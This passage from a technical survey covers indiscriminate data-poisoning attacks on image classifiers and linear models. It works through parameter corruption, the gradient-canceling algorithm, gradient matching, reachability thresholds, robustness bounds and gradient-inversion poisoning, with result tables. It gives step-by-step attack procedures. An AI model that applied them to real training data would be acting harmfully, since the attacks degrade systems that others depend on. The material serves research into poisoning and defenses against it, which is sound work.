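Parameter corruption provides much worse targets. The attacker edits a trained model's weights directly, within a size limit, and does not touch the training data. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the method to measure how sensitive networks are to changes in their weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss and the edit $a$ must have length $c$, the edit that raises the loss fastest is

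$$a = c \, \frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

This is a training step in reverse that raises the loss instead of lowering it. If the limit applies to each weight separately, every weight changes by the maximum amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker can also change only the weights with the largest gradients.

Small changes to a network's weights can greatly reduce its accuracy. When Sun and colleagues changed each weight of a ResNet-34 by 0.001, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.5% to 22.2%, while random changes of the same size made almost no difference. With millions of weights, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so moving along it hardly changes the loss. Changing only 100 weights, chosen by their gradients, by 1 each reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

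In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu, who also developed TGDA, used this gradient-based method (GradPC) to make targets. They capped the edit at a percentage of the size of the original weights. On MNIST, edits of up to 50% lowered the accuracy of all three models by 20 to 25 points, and edits of up to 100% lowered it by 66.90 to 86.15 points.

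At a limit of 10%, random edits lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 27.13 points, while GradPC lowered it by only 0.44. One possible reason is that the gradient of a fully trained model is close to zero and so gives little guidance about larger edits. Bad models are easy to find near a good one, but it is harder to find one at which a small amount of poison can hold training.

### The gradient-canceling algorithm

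Gradient canceling (GC) extends the KKT attack to any differentiable loss, including those of deep networks. Let $g(\mu)$ be the average gradient of the clean data at the target and $g(\nu)$ the average gradient of the poison there. The average gradient over the mixed training set is zero when

$$(1-\lambda)\, g(\mu) + \lambda\, g(\nu) = 0$$

Dividing by 1 − λ replaces the second weight with the poison budget ε. The attacker then solves

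$$\min_{\text{poison}} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \big\| g(\mu) + \varepsilon \, g(\nu) \big\|^2$$

The one-weight model from the discussion of TGDA shows what canceling the clean gradient requires. There, the clean data pulls the weight towards 0 and the poison pulls it towards $x$ with strength ε. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at $w = 1$. The clean gradient at that point is 1 and the poison's is $1 - x$, so the attacker needs

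$$1 + \varepsilon (1 - x) = 0, \qquad x = 1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The attacker needs $x = 2$ with a budget of 100% and $x \approx 34.3$ with a budget of 3%. If no input may exceed 10, training with the 3% budget ends at about 0.29 instead of 1. Lu, Kamath and Yu saw the same pattern in a linear regression with two-dimensional data. GC reached the target at every budget they tried, but the poisoned points lay further from the clean data when there were fewer of them.

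For a neural network, the attack runs as follows:

1. Train a model on clean data and edit its weights with GradPC to obtain the target.
2. Calculate the average gradient of the clean data at the target. This needs doing only once.
3. Copy a random sample of training images, with their labels, to serve as the initial poison.
4. Calculate the poison's average gradient at the target, multiply it by ε and add it to the clean gradient. Call the result the mismatch, $m$.
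5. Change all the poisoned images slightly to make $m$ shorter, and go back to step 4.

For a poisoned image $x_j$ and a clean training set of $n$ images, the gradient in step 5 is

$$\frac{1}{n} \nabla_{x_j} \big( \nabla_w \ell(x_j, y_j;\, w_{tar}) \cdot m \big)$$

with $m$ held fixed. TGDA ends each attacker step with a similar calculation, but it first has to solve a large system of equations to find the vector that takes the place of $m$. GC gets $m$ by adding two gradients.

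The attack needs no inner training loop because the target model's weights never change. Lu, Kamath and Yu ran it for 1,000 epochs. If each epoch is one pass over the poison, a 3% budget on MNIST takes 1.26 million image evaluations, each requiring a few times as much computation as an ordinary training evaluation. Training the victim for 100 epochs takes about 4.3 million ordinary evaluations. By this estimate, making the poison takes roughly as much computation as training the victim once.

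To choose a target, Lu, Kamath and Yu prepared several candidates using edits of different sizes and discarded those that their reachability threshold τ ruled out at the available budget. They ran gradient canceling on the rest and dropped targets for which the objective stayed too high. Of the remaining targets, they chose the one that caused the largest accuracy drop on validation images.

### Why a zero gradient is not enough

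A deep network's loss is not convex, so its gradient can also be zero at a saddle point, where the loss still falls in some directions, or at a peak. Ordinary training tends to move away from such points. GC doesn't check the curvature at the target, although Lu, Kamath and Yu note that an attacker could add a curvature requirement.

Even if the target is a true minimum, it is only one of many, and the poison's gradients may be very different at the minimum the victim reaches. Some of the other minima are just as good for the attacker, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its predictions. But GC does not remove the ordinary, accurate solutions.

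The results suggest this is less of a problem than it might be. Lu, Kamath and Yu used roughly one to two and a half times as much poison as clean data, depending on the model. In all five experiments, the accuracy drop after retraining came within two points of the target's own drop. Similar accuracy does not prove that the weights are similar, but the match would be a strange coincidence if the target had no influence on where training ended.

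However, every retrained model started from the same random seed. This makes the comparison between attacks fairer, but it does not test whether the poison works on a victim with different initial weights. If the clean model that GradPC edited also started from this seed, the victim would have had the same initial weights as that model, making it more likely to end up near it. Suya and colleagues found that their attack on a network became weaker and less reliable without this advantage. Tests with many seeds would show whether GC has the same weakness.

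### Accuracy lost to gradient canceling

The table gives the accuracy drops, in percentage points, for poison with no limit on its pixel values. The "target" column gives the drop caused by editing the weights directly, without poison.

| Data set and victim | Clean accuracy | Target | GC, ε = 3% | GC, ε = 10% | GC, ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
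| MNIST, fully connected network | 98.04% | 20.03 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

At a 3% budget, TGDA lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 by 5.54 points and that of ResNet-34 by 4.42, so GC did between two and three times as much damage. The gap is wider on MNIST, where GC caused the convolutional network to make 955 extra mistakes on 10,000 test images and TGDA caused 111. Lu and colleagues had hoped for attacks whose accuracy drop far exceeds the poison budget, and GC's drop on CIFAR-10 is more than four times the budget.

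The ranking of the models also changes. On MNIST, TGDA had done the least damage to the convolutional network, which suggested that this kind of network resists poisoning best. Under GC, the convolutional network loses more accuracy than the fully connected one at every budget, so its apparent resistance may have been partly due to a weakness in TGDA.

GC's advantage over TGDA shrinks when poison is plentiful. On ResNet-18, increasing the budget from 10% to 100% adds less than two points to GC's accuracy drop, which is already close to that of the target model. TGDA is not limited by a target, and its drop of 17.21 points at 100% nearly matches GC's 18.33. To do more harm, a GC attacker needs a worse target, which usually takes more poison to reach.

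A 3% budget is far below what Lu, Kamath and Yu calculate is needed to hold training at any of these targets. The poison cancels only part of the clean gradient, so training ends somewhere between the clean model and the target, or perhaps elsewhere. As with the KKT attack, the poison can still do a lot of harm without reaching its target.

Another experiment suggests that much of the improvement over TGDA comes from the choice of target model. Lu, Kamath and Yu used the models that TGDA had produced on MNIST with a 100% budget as targets for GC. With 3% poison, GC then lowered accuracy by 2.66 points for logistic regression, 1.39 for the fully connected network and 0.98 for the convolutional network. These drops are slightly smaller than TGDA's own at 3%. Canceling gradients can move training towards a bad model with little compute, but without GradPC it lowers accuracy only a little.

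### Matching gradients instead of canceling them

Gradient matching also compares gradients at fixed weights, but it uses the clean model's weights instead of a target model's. Geiping (2020) designed it for targeted attacks in *Witches' Brew* and used it to make networks trained from scratch on ImageNet misclassify chosen images. The attacker works out which change in the weights would cause the desired mistake, then alters training images so that ordinary training on them moves the weights in the same direction.

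An availability attack aims to make the model misclassify everything, so the attacker needs a reversed loss, which falls as the model gets worse. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the usual loss is $-\log p$ and the reversed one is $-\log(1-p)$. At $p = 0.99$ the reversed loss is about 4.6, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.01. The attacker makes the poison's ordinary gradient point in the same direction as the reversed loss's gradient on clean data.

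Gradient matching compares only the directions of the gradients, because the two losses can have gradients of very different magnitudes. The poison's gradient may therefore be too small to move training far from the clean model. The opposing gradient from the clean data also grows as the model gets worse, and gradient matching does not calculate where the two will balance. In the linear regression test, it ended at different weights for each budget, while GC always reached its target.

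Lu, Kamath and Yu ran gradient matching with added poison on the same five models:

| Data set and victim | TGDA, ε = 3% | Gradient matching, ε = 3% | Gradient matching, ε = 10% | Gradient matching, ε = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 2.79 | 3.33 | 8.14 | 12.13 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 1.50 | 2.82 | 3.71 | 4.03 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.11 | 2.01 | 3.80 | 6.94 |
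| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.54 | 6.01 | 7.62 | 9.80 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 4.42 | 5.53 | 7.72 | 10.85 |

At a 3% poisoning budget, GC does at least twice as much damage as gradient matching on all five models. Gradient matching does more damage than TGDA on all five, though only by about half a point on CIFAR-10, and it does so without a game, a surrogate that responds to the poison, or an inverse Hessian. At a 100% budget, TGDA does more damage than gradient matching on three of the five models, including both of the larger networks.

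### Keeping the pixels in range

The drops reported so far come from poison that may contain impossible pixel values, such as darker than black or brighter than white. Ordinary image files cannot store such values, so an attacker could not supply them by uploading images to the web. The victim would have to accept arrays of numbers without checking them.

Lu, Kamath and Yu also measured the damage on MNIST after clipping the poison to the range of the clean training data. (The unclipped 3% drop for logistic regression is 22.79 here and 22.97 in their main results, probably because of a typing error.)

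| Victim | ε = 3%, unclipped | ε = 3%, clipped | ε = 10%, unclipped | ε = 10%, clipped | ε = 100%, unclipped | ε = 100%, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 11.28 | 63.83 | 26.77 | 67.01 | 28.99 |
| Fully connected network | 6.10 | 3.25 | 9.77 | 5.10 | 12.05 | 6.53 |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.87 | 20.10 | 12.50 | 23.80 | 13.32 |

Clipping removes between 38% and 58% of the damage. The one-weight example suggests that this is because a small amount of poison has to be extreme to offset a large amount of clean data, and clipping removes extreme values. Even at a 100% budget, clipped poison harms the convolutional network less than unclipped poison does at 10%.

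Clipped GC still does more damage than TGDA or gradient matching at 3%, but its lead over gradient matching on the fully connected network shrinks to 0.43 points. Keeping the pixels in range at every step might weaken the attack less than clipping the finished images, because the attack could adjust the remaining pixels to compensate.

The clipping test covers only MNIST. If clipping reduced the damage by a similar share on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 would lose about 7 or 8 points at a 3% budget instead of 13.73, which is still more than TGDA's 5.54. This estimate is rough because photographs and handwritten digits differ in how much of the pixel range they use.

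### Replacing clean images

An attacker with access to the victim's database could replace clean images instead of just adding poison. Lu, Kamath and Yu tested this at a 3% budget by removing about 3% of the clean MNIST images at random. The accuracy drop rose from 22.97 to 23.10 points for logistic regression, from 6.10 to 6.35 for the fully connected network and from 9.55 to 9.62 for the convolutional one. With a single seed, differences this small could be due to chance.

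Removing images at random should make little difference, since the remaining 97% have almost the same average gradient as the full set. Lu, Kamath and Yu point out that removing the most informative images might do more harm. Their result suggests that an attacker who can only add images can do nearly as much harm as one who replaces randomly chosen images.

### Later uses of the method

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) applies GC to classifiers built on frozen networks and treats it as the strongest available attack in that setting. For networks trained in full, *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) reports a worst-case attack that reduces accuracy to chance level with as little as 1% poison.

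Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later applied the theory behind GC to targeted attacks in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They wanted to predict, without running any attacks, which test images are hardest to attack. They start from a clean model and find the smallest single gradient step that makes it misclassify a given image as a chosen class. They then use the weights after this small parameter corruption as the target and calculate the threshold τ for reaching them.

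Their tests also show that gradient matching, in its original role, can give very different results depending on the image and the class the attacker chooses, even with the same budget and network. With 1% poison on CIFAR-10, they ran 900 attacks on 100 pictures of planes, repeating each attack with eight different sets of initial weights. The average success rate was 78.94%, but about 17% of the attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time.

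## How much poison a chosen bad model requires

With a 3% budget, gradient canceling (GC) greatly lowered accuracy but did not hold training at any of its targets. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* calculates a threshold, τ, for how much poison is needed to hold training at a target. The threshold depends only on the target and the clean data, so an attacker can compute it before making any poison.

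### Reachable models

A target $w$ is reachable at a poisoned share λ if some allowed poison makes the average gradient of the mixed data zero at $w$:

$$(1-\lambda)\, g(\mu) + \lambda\, g(\nu) = 0 \quad \text{for some } \nu \in \Gamma$$

As before, $g(\mu)$ and $g(\nu)$ are the average gradients at the target for the clean data and the poison. Γ is the set of poison the attacker may use, such as images whose pixels stay in the normal range. GC searches Γ for a suitable ν, and the target is reachable if one exists.

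A target that is reachable with some amount of poison is also reachable with more, because the extra points can be copies of clean data. At λ = 1 the clean gradient drops out of the equation, which helps explain why attacks that modify every training image do much more damage. For a deep network, though, a zero gradient at the target does not guarantee that training will end there.

### Linear regression can go anywhere

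Least-squares regression predicts a number $y$ as $w \cdot x$ and has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot x)^2$. The gradient of one example is $(w \cdot x - y)\,x$. To reach any target with any budget ε, the attacker can put all the poison at a single point:

$$x = g(\mu), \qquad y = w \cdot x + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The target's error on this point is $-1/\varepsilon$, so the point's gradient is $-g(\mu)/\varepsilon$. Multiplying by $\varepsilon$ gives $-g(\mu)$, which exactly cancels the clean gradient. With a smaller budget, the attacker only needs a more extreme label, about 33 units above the target's prediction at 3% and 1,000 units at 0.1%. Statisticians have long known that one outlier can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far; this construction also lets the attacker choose where the fit ends up.

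### Logistic regression has a threshold

In logistic regression with two classes, let $y$ be 1 or −1 and let $t = y\,(w \cdot x)$ be the margin, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-t})$, and the component of its gradient along $w$, multiplied by the length of $w$, is

$$\langle w, \nabla_w \ell \rangle = \frac{-t}{1 + e^{t}}$$

If the value is negative, a training step on the example lengthens $w$ and makes the model more confident; if it is positive, the step shortens $w$. When the target is more confident than the clean data justifies, training on the clean data shortens $w$, so the poison has to lengthen it by the same amount.

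Only examples that the target already classifies correctly can lengthen $w$, and each can do so only weakly, because $t$ is small near the decision boundary and the loss is almost flat far from it. The largest value of $t/(1+e^t)$ is about 0.28, at $t \approx 1.28$, where the model gives the example's label a probability of 78%. The exact maximum is $\mathcal{W}(1/e)$, where Lambert's function $\mathcal{W}(z)$ is the number that gives $z$ when multiplied by its own exponential.

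The average over all the poison cannot exceed this maximum either, so the budget must satisfy

$$\varepsilon \ge \tau = \max\left\{ \frac{\langle w, g(\mu) \rangle}{\mathcal{W}(1/e)},\; 0 \right\} \approx \max\{3.6\,\langle w, g(\mu)\rangle,\; 0\}$$

Below τ, no poison can keep training at the target, however extreme its inputs. Above τ, copies of one well-placed example are enough if inputs have no limits, and training ends at the target because the loss is convex. If inputs are limited, the attacker needs at least τ and may need more. The support vector machine's loss gives a similar threshold, with 1 in place of 0.28.

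Shortening $w$ has no such limit, because a badly misclassified example can have an arbitrarily large gradient. Chi and Scott (2011), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, call this effect implosion and cite a 2002 result by Croux and colleagues that, with $p$ input variables, $2p$ outliers can shrink the coefficients arbitrarily close to zero. A few outliers can therefore make all of a logistic regression model's predictions uncertain, but making them confidently wrong takes a substantial share of the data.

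### Three training points

Lu, Kamath and Yu illustrate the threshold with three clean points on a line. The points at −1 and 1 are positive, and the point at 0 is negative. The model has a slope and a bias, which is the weight on a constant input of 1. Training gives weights $w_*$ with a slope of 0 and a bias of ln 2, so the model assigns every point a 2/3 probability of being positive, which matches the share of positive points.

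If the target is instead $2w_*$, the probability rises to 80%. In the bias direction, each positive point has a gradient of −0.2 and the negative point has 0.8, for an average of 0.133. Multiplying by the target's bias of 1.386 gives 0.185, and dividing by 0.278 gives τ ≈ 0.66, so the attacker needs poison equal to about two-thirds of the clean data. (The published figure is 0.67 because of intermediate rounding.)

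Adding two positive examples at 0 confirms this. Four of the five examples are then positive, so training converges to a probability of 80%. Two poisoned points for three clean ones is a budget of 66.7%, just above the threshold.

The original weights $w_*$ need no poison. For smaller multiples of $w_*$, τ is zero, so any positive amount of poison is enough. But the result for smaller multiples assumes that the attacker can also change the constant input, which the victim's software normally supplies. If the constant is fixed at 1, the attacker needs negative examples equal to about 14% of the clean data to reach half of $w_*$.

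All these models classify every point as positive, so they make the same single mistake. The amount of poison they require ranges from zero to two-thirds the amount of clean data because τ depends on the model's confidence, which doesn't affect its accuracy.

GC behaved as the theory predicts on this example. With a budget of 52%, it did not reach $2w_*$ at any learning rate that Lu, Kamath and Yu tried. Dividing the target by 1.1 lowered τ to 0.51, and GC then reached the new target immediately.

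### More classes and deeper networks

A model with $c$ classes gives each class $k$ a score $h_k$ and a probability $p_k$. For an example labelled $y$, the component along the weights becomes the average score, weighted by probability, minus the score of the labelled class. It cannot fall below $-\mathcal{W}((c-1)/e)$, so the threshold is

$$\tau(c) = \max\left\{ \frac{\text{clean average of } \left(\sum_k p_k h_k - h_y\right)}{\mathcal{W}\big((c-1)/e\big)},\; 0 \right\}$$

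The denominator is 0.28 for two classes, 1.10 for ten and 3.15 for the 200 classes of TinyImageNet. The threshold falls as the number of classes grows, because a single poisoned example can have a stronger effect on training when there are more wrong classes whose scores it lowers.

The same formula applies to a neural network's last layer, but there it gives only a necessary condition. To hold training at the target, the poison has to cancel the gradient for every weight in every layer, while the formula checks a single number calculated from the last layer. If the budget is below τ(c), the target is unreachable, but even with a larger budget, a suitable poison may not exist. The same is true of a linear model with more than two classes, because the formula checks only one combination of its weights.

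### How well the thresholds predict the results

Lu, Kamath and Yu list the two-class threshold, τ(2), for their main experiments, even though the data sets have 10 or 200 classes. They found it much more indicative than the proven bound, τ(c), which is about 4 times smaller for ten classes and 11 times smaller for TinyImageNet. The table compares the two thresholds and gives GC's accuracy drop as a percentage of the target's drop.

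| Data set and victim | τ(2), reported | τ(c), proven bound | Damage at ε = 3% | Damage at ε = 10% | Damage at ε = τ(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 1.15 | 0.29 | 32% | 90% | 98% |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 2.48 | 0.63 | 30% | 49% | 95% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.25 | 39% | 81% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.29 | 0.33 | 63% | 76% | 92% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 53% | 65% | 92% |

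GC comes close to the target's full damage when the budget equals τ(2), which supports reporting that threshold. But the damage does not jump at either threshold. For logistic regression, GC did 90% of the damage with less than a tenth of the τ(2) budget. On TinyImageNet, a 10% budget is slightly above the proven bound, but GC did only 65% of the damage. Either no poison set of that size can reach the target, or GC failed to find one.

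The test that used TGDA's models as targets for GC suggests that τ(2) is not a real limit. TGDA produced the logistic regression model with a budget of only 100%, which would be impossible if the model's τ(2) of 2.33 were a true minimum. The ten-class bound, about 0.59, is compatible with that budget. Unless TGDA's victim stopped training well short of a zero gradient, τ(2) is better read as a rough guide to how much poison GC needs than as the minimum for any attack.

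The same experiment shows that GC can miss a target that another attack has already reached. Given the same 100% budget, GC lowered accuracy by only 5.53 percentage points, while its target, a model produced by TGDA, had lost 8.97.

Lu, Kamath and Yu also tracked the gradient that remained at the target while GC ran. On MNIST, the gradient levelled off above zero whenever the budget was below τ(2), and it stayed higher when the budget was further below. The theory predicts this for two-class logistic regression, where the poison must leave at least $0.28\,(\tau - \varepsilon)$ of the clean gradient's component along $w$ uncancelled. But with MNIST's ten classes, an optimizer that had got stuck could produce the same curve.

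The clearest tests use two classes, for which a budget of τ is both necessary and sufficient. On a data set of 200 points in the plane, GC took logistic regression from 100% accuracy to 0% only when the budget reached τ. The results were similar for artificial data with ten features and for telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, but the budget GC needed matched τ less closely as the number of input dimensions grew. Lu, Kamath and Yu think this is mainly because GC's optimization gets harder.

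Xu and colleagues tested whether τ(c) can also predict how hard it is to make a network misread a particular image. For each CIFAR-10 class, they compared the easiest wrong label to induce with the hardest. The average threshold was higher for the harder label in eight of the ten classes, all but dogs and horses. However, the thresholds varied more between images than between the two labels, so τ is a weak predictor for any single image. All the averages were below 0.34%, about a hundredth of the 33% needed to reach the ruined ResNet-18 in the table.

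### Why a near miss still does damage

To reach a target model, the poison has to reproduce the target's weights exactly, but a model with very different weights can make the same mistakes. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on which side of the boundary an input falls, and multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not move the boundary. Moving the boundary to the target's position without making the model as confident as the target does the same harm with less poison.

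*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) calculates how large this saving can be when there is no clean data and the learner only has a penalty on large weights, $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|w\|^2$. For logistic regression without a bias, the fewest examples that can teach given weights $w$ is $\rho\|w\|^2$ divided by about 0.28, the same constant as in τ, and rounded up. If ρ = 1 and the weights have length 10, that is 360 examples, whereas teaching only the boundary takes one. A real attacker saves less because clean data also makes the boundary harder to change.

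Lu, Kamath and Yu tested the effect by halving their MNIST targets, which kept the targets' accuracy the same.

| Victim | τ(2), original target | τ(2), halved target | Drop at ε = 3%, original | Drop at ε = 3%, halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.15 | 0.54 | 22.97 | 44.11 |
| Fully connected network | 2.48 | 1.41 | 6.10 | 9.29 |
| Convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.42 | 9.55 | 12.03 |

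The damage to logistic regression nearly doubled. The increases on the two networks were smaller but still larger than the entire drop that TGDA caused at this budget. GC can therefore do more damage with 3% poison than its main results show, since those use the original targets. Halving may not be the best choice, and Lu, Kamath and Yu left other scales for later work. But as the target's weights shrink toward zero, the classes' scores move closer together, so a small error in canceling the gradient can change the predictions.

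An attack that misses its target model can reduce accuracy more than one that reaches it. With a 100% budget and the halved target, logistic regression lost 79.55 points of accuracy, although the target had lost only 70.87. The loss is convex, so training would have ended at the target if the gradients had canceled completely. Instead, it evidently ended at a less accurate model.

### Counting points by comparing losses

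Before the work on τ, Suya and colleagues had derived a lower bound for convex models by comparing the target with a rival model $w'$. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the poison has to make up for the target's higher loss on the clean data. Leaving out the penalty on large weights, the number of poisoned points must be at least

$$\frac{L(D_{tr},\, w_{tar}) - L(D_{tr},\, w')}{\max_{x,y}\,\big[\ell(x, y;\, w') - \ell(x, y;\, w_{tar})\big]}$$

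where $L$ is a sum over the clean training set, not an average. If the target's clean loss is 1,000 higher than the rival's and no single example can favor the target by more than 4, the attacker needs at least 250 points. Every rival gives a valid bound, so Suya and colleagues calculated it for each model that their attack passed through and kept the highest.

The attack on the support vector machine telling 1s from 7s used 5,458 points to reach a model with about 10% error. The lower bound was 3,850, or 30% of the clean data. For a model with about 5% error, the attack used 1,737 points, about twice the bound of 874. The gap was narrower on Adult, a census data set, where the attacker wanted the model to misclassify one subgroup. The attack used 1,866 points there and the bound was 1,667, so no attack could have reached that model with much less poison.

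Suya and colleagues could not give a bound for logistic regression because they had no reliable way to find the maximum in the denominator. The threshold τ avoids this problem. If the rival is a very slightly shrunken copy of the target, the formula reduces to τ times the number of clean points, and the maximum is the known constant 0.28. Comparing losses is still useful when inputs are limited, since another rival may then give a higher bound.

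### Limits on every attack

All these bounds apply to one chosen model, but an attacker would be happy with any bad one. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, therefore fixed the budget and asked how much damage the best possible attack could do. For a support vector machine, they proved that the error after poisoning is at most

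$$L_c + \varepsilon\,(1 + S)$$

Here $L_c$ is the clean model's average loss on clean data, and $S$ is the range of scores the clean model can give to the inputs the attacker may use. The proof relies on two facts. The poisoned model fits the mix of clean and poisoned data at least as well as the clean model does, and every clean example it gets wrong adds at least 1 to its loss. If $L_c$ = 0.05 and $S$ = 4, no attack with a 3% budget can push the error above 20%. If the attacker can use any input, $S$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

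The bound suggests that data is hard to poison when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker cannot use extreme inputs. To test this, Suya and colleagues ran four attacks with 3% poison on seven two-class data sets and recorded the largest increase in error. In the table, "separation" is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.

| Data set | Clean error | Increase in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread within classes | Separation ÷ range open to attacker |
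|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (income) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (dog or fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The two ratios separate the robust data sets from the vulnerable ones, but clean error does not. With the same budget and kind of model, the damage varies more than tenfold across data sets. An attack's success on spam filtering is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on digits.

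Seven data sets can only establish a correlation. Suya and colleagues also calculated the ratios from correctly classified test examples only, which matters for Adult because its clean error is high. Their theory is complete only for a simplified case with one input and two bell-shaped classes of equal spread. There, the best attack places all its poison at the two ends of the allowed range, with the wrong labels. If the attack is strong enough, it reverses the classifier. Otherwise, it only shifts the boundary. For classes whose centers are four standard deviations apart, a reversal would raise the error from 2.3% to 97.7%, but wide separation also makes a reversal harder.

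Some theoretical results assume the worst case instead of typical data. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) considers a learner that picks whichever rule makes the fewest mistakes on its training set. An attacker who changes the labels of slightly more than 1.5% of the examples, without adding any data, may be able to force an error of at least 3%. Intuitively, if just over half the labels in some region are wrong, the wrong rule fits that region better.

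Wang, Levine and Feizi's 2022 Lethal Dose Conjecture concerns attacks on a single test example. Under the conjecture, if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get that test example right, a training set of $N$ examples should tolerate an amount of poison proportional to $N/n$. Easy tasks would then tolerate a larger share of poison than hard ones. Suya and colleagues point out that $n$ is usually unknown, and that the conjecture may overstate the power of attackers who can only add data and want to lower overall accuracy.

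*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates a boundary around all the weights that gradient-based training of a neural network could produce when an attacker changes a limited number of examples. τ, by contrast, concerns whether training can reach one particular bad model. No attack within the assumed limits can push the weights outside the boundary, but the boundary may also enclose many models that no attack can reach.

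## Poison that imitates malicious gradient updates

In nearly all the attacks so far, the attacker finishes the poison before the victim starts training, and poisoning a few percent of the data this way has not ruined a deep network. Bouaziz and colleagues reduced a network to chance-level accuracy with 1% poison, but their attacker sees the network's current weights at every training step and makes new poison each time. The method comes from research on distributed training, where a dishonest participant can do damage without supplying any data.

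### Gradient attacks

Federated learning is one form of distributed training. In the simplest version, participants send gradients instead of trained models to a server, which averages them to take each training step. Since the server never sees their data, a participant can carry out a gradient attack by reporting a vector that no data produced. Researchers often call such participants Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on unreliable computers.

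Suppose nine honest participants report a gradient of 1 for some weight. If a tenth reports −19, the average becomes −1, and the weight moves the correct distance in the wrong direction. With more honest participants, the attacker only needs to report a larger negative value. Blanchard and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single malicious participant can ruin training when the server uses a plain average.

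A participant can also poison the data and then compute its gradient honestly. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes that this makes data poisoning a special case of sending bad updates, so gradient attacks are at least as powerful. It is much less obvious that data poisoning can be as powerful as gradient attacks.

### The equivalence for convex models

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that it can when the loss is convex. They studied personalized federated learning, in which each user $n$ has a personal model $\theta_n$ and a penalty ties all the personal models to a shared global model $\rho$. One version minimizes

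$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n) + c \sum_n \|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$$

where $L_n$ is the loss on user $n$'s data and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

According to the theorem, a user can steer $\rho$ to any given target for the global model with gradients that converge if and only if the user can bring $\rho$ as close to that target as desired with a fixed data set. Besides convexity and a constant learning rate, the theorem requires that a user who supplies enough consistent data gets back a personal model close to the one that labelled the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this condition.

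To turn a gradient attack into data, the attacker waits for the malicious gradient to converge and finds a personal model that would apply the same gradient to $\rho$. The attacker then makes up inputs, labels them with that model, and submits enough labeled examples for training to recover the model.

The theorem doesn't limit how much poisoned data the attack needs or how strange that data looks. In linear regression one point is again enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and its label with the square of that number. On MNIST, Farhadkhani and colleagues used 2,000 poisoned images against ten honest users with 6,000 images each, and made the global model classify every digit as the next one up. Many of the poisoned images had impossible pixel values, and an attack using only normal values needed far more data.

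The 2,000 images are a budget of 3.3%, but this is not comparable with 3.3% poison in an ordinary training set. With the squared penalty, the global model is the plain average of the personal models, so the attacker's model has a weight of one eleventh however few images the attacker supplies. That model can also be extreme. If the ten honest models stayed at 0, an attacker's model at 11 would move the average to 1. Changing the penalty to the unsquared distance limits each user's influence, which was enough to defeat the gradient version of the attack.

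The theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Their loss isn't convex, and since different weights can give identical predictions, training on data labelled by one model need not recover that model's weights. There was also reason to doubt that images could imitate arbitrary gradients, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, while the small convolutional network that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked has 1.6 million weights. Most possible gradients for such a network probably correspond to no image.

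### Turning a gradient into images

Bouaziz and colleagues used gradient inversion to search for poison images that imitate a malicious gradient. The technique comes from privacy attacks, in which someone who sees a participant's gradient searches for the training images that produced it. Those images must exist, but there may be no images that produce a given malicious gradient, so the attacker can only look for images whose gradient comes close.

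At each training step, the attack runs as follows:

1. Take the victim's current weights and compute the gradient for each image in a batch of similar, clean images that the attacker owns.
2. Use these gradients to choose a harmful gradient.
3. Adjust a set of poisoned images until their average gradient is as close as possible to the harmful one, or has the same effect on the batch. After each adjustment, clip the pixels to the normal range.
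4. Add the images to the victim's next batch. The victim computes all the gradients itself and updates the weights.

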